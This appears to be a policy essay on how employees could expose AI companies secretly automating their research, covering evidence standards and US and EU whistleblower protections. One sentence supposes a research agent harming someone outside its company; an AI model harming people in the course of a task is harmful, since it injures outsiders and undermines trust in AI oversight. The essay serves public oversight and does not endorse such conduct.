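Suppose employees make undocumented claims of dramatic acceleration at 60% of companies that are automating their research and at 40% of companies that are not. Such a claim is 1.5 times as likely at an automating company, so it raises an initial 20% probability of automation to 27%. Suppose also that documents showing automation leak and survive checking at 10% of automating companies, and that forged or misread documents do so at 0.5% of the others. Such documents are 20 times as likely at an automating company, so they raise the initial 20% to 83%. If no documents appear, the probability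 falls only from 20% to 18%, because most automating companies would not have leaked any.

The most convincing documents would show agents directing research over a long period. Logs could record which agent proposed an experiment, who approved it and what happened next. A large set of internal messages would be harder to forge than one screenshot. An internal paper describing a new method would let other researchers test the method themselves. Evidence that an agent had harmed someone outside the company might get more attention, but it would show little about who chooses the experiments.

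Outside confirmation matters as much as the documents. The Mythos leak was credible because Fortune had a Cambridge security researcher examine the files and Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed. A company hiding its research would probably refuse to comment, so a journalist would need a second source or an external sign that fits the claim, such as unexplained growth in compute.

The response to METR's November assessment shows that people will take a documented account seriously. Two weeks later, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that fears of an imminent AI catastrophe were higher than ever, and traced them to that report. An employee acting alone rarely has METR's access to internal records. METR also had Anthropic's permission, so the response to its report is only a rough guide to how people would treat an unauthorised leak.

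### Legal protection in the United States

Taking documents to prove a claim also increases an employee's legal risk. US trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to people who disclose them to a journalist. An employee who sees a danger that breaks no law may have no protected way to report it.

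Whistleblower law leaves a serious gap for employees who would report research automation, because automating research is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger protection, explains that federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger only when government employees make them. Protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, although New York goes further.

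California's SB 53 protects some AI workers who report catastrophic dangers, but research automation by itself does not meet the law's threshold for catastrophe. It also protects them if they report a violation of the law, such as a false public statement about whether the company is following its own safety framework. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out an engineer who maintains research agents.

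Securities law may offer better protection if the company has misled investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their information, and has awarded more than $2 billion in total since 2010, according to Scher. An employee who knew that the company had lied to investors about who directs its research could report the lie to the SEC. If the company had said nothing, the employee would usually have no violation to report.

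Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to close part of the gap. It would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act.

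Even a good law could not remove every risk to a person who speaks out. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers dispute this and say their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs. Koch sides with the researchers, but the public facts don't settle who is right. Either way, other employees may now be more reluctant to speak to evaluators, which would lower p.

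### Legal protection in the European Union

Whistleblowers in the EU gained stronger protection on August 2, 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover reports of AI Act breaches. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that people who used the European Commission's reporting tool before then had to rely mainly on confidentiality. The Commission should tell whistleblowers within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done about their reports.

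The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, notes that it protects them from retaliation only if they have a contract under EU law. Staff in the United States would have to use the separate SEC procedure. Many of the people who know most about research automation at OpenAI and Anthropic work in California, so the European rules may protect a supplier in Dublin better than a researcher in San Francisco. A whistleblower's report must also concern a possible breach of the AI Act, and using agents to do research does not in itself breach the Act.

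Employees could take their concerns to outside auditors, who work more closely with the developer than journalists do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to internal records could check an employee's claim directly, which a journalist usually cannot. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and employees will go to the auditor only if they trust that they won't lose their jobs for it.
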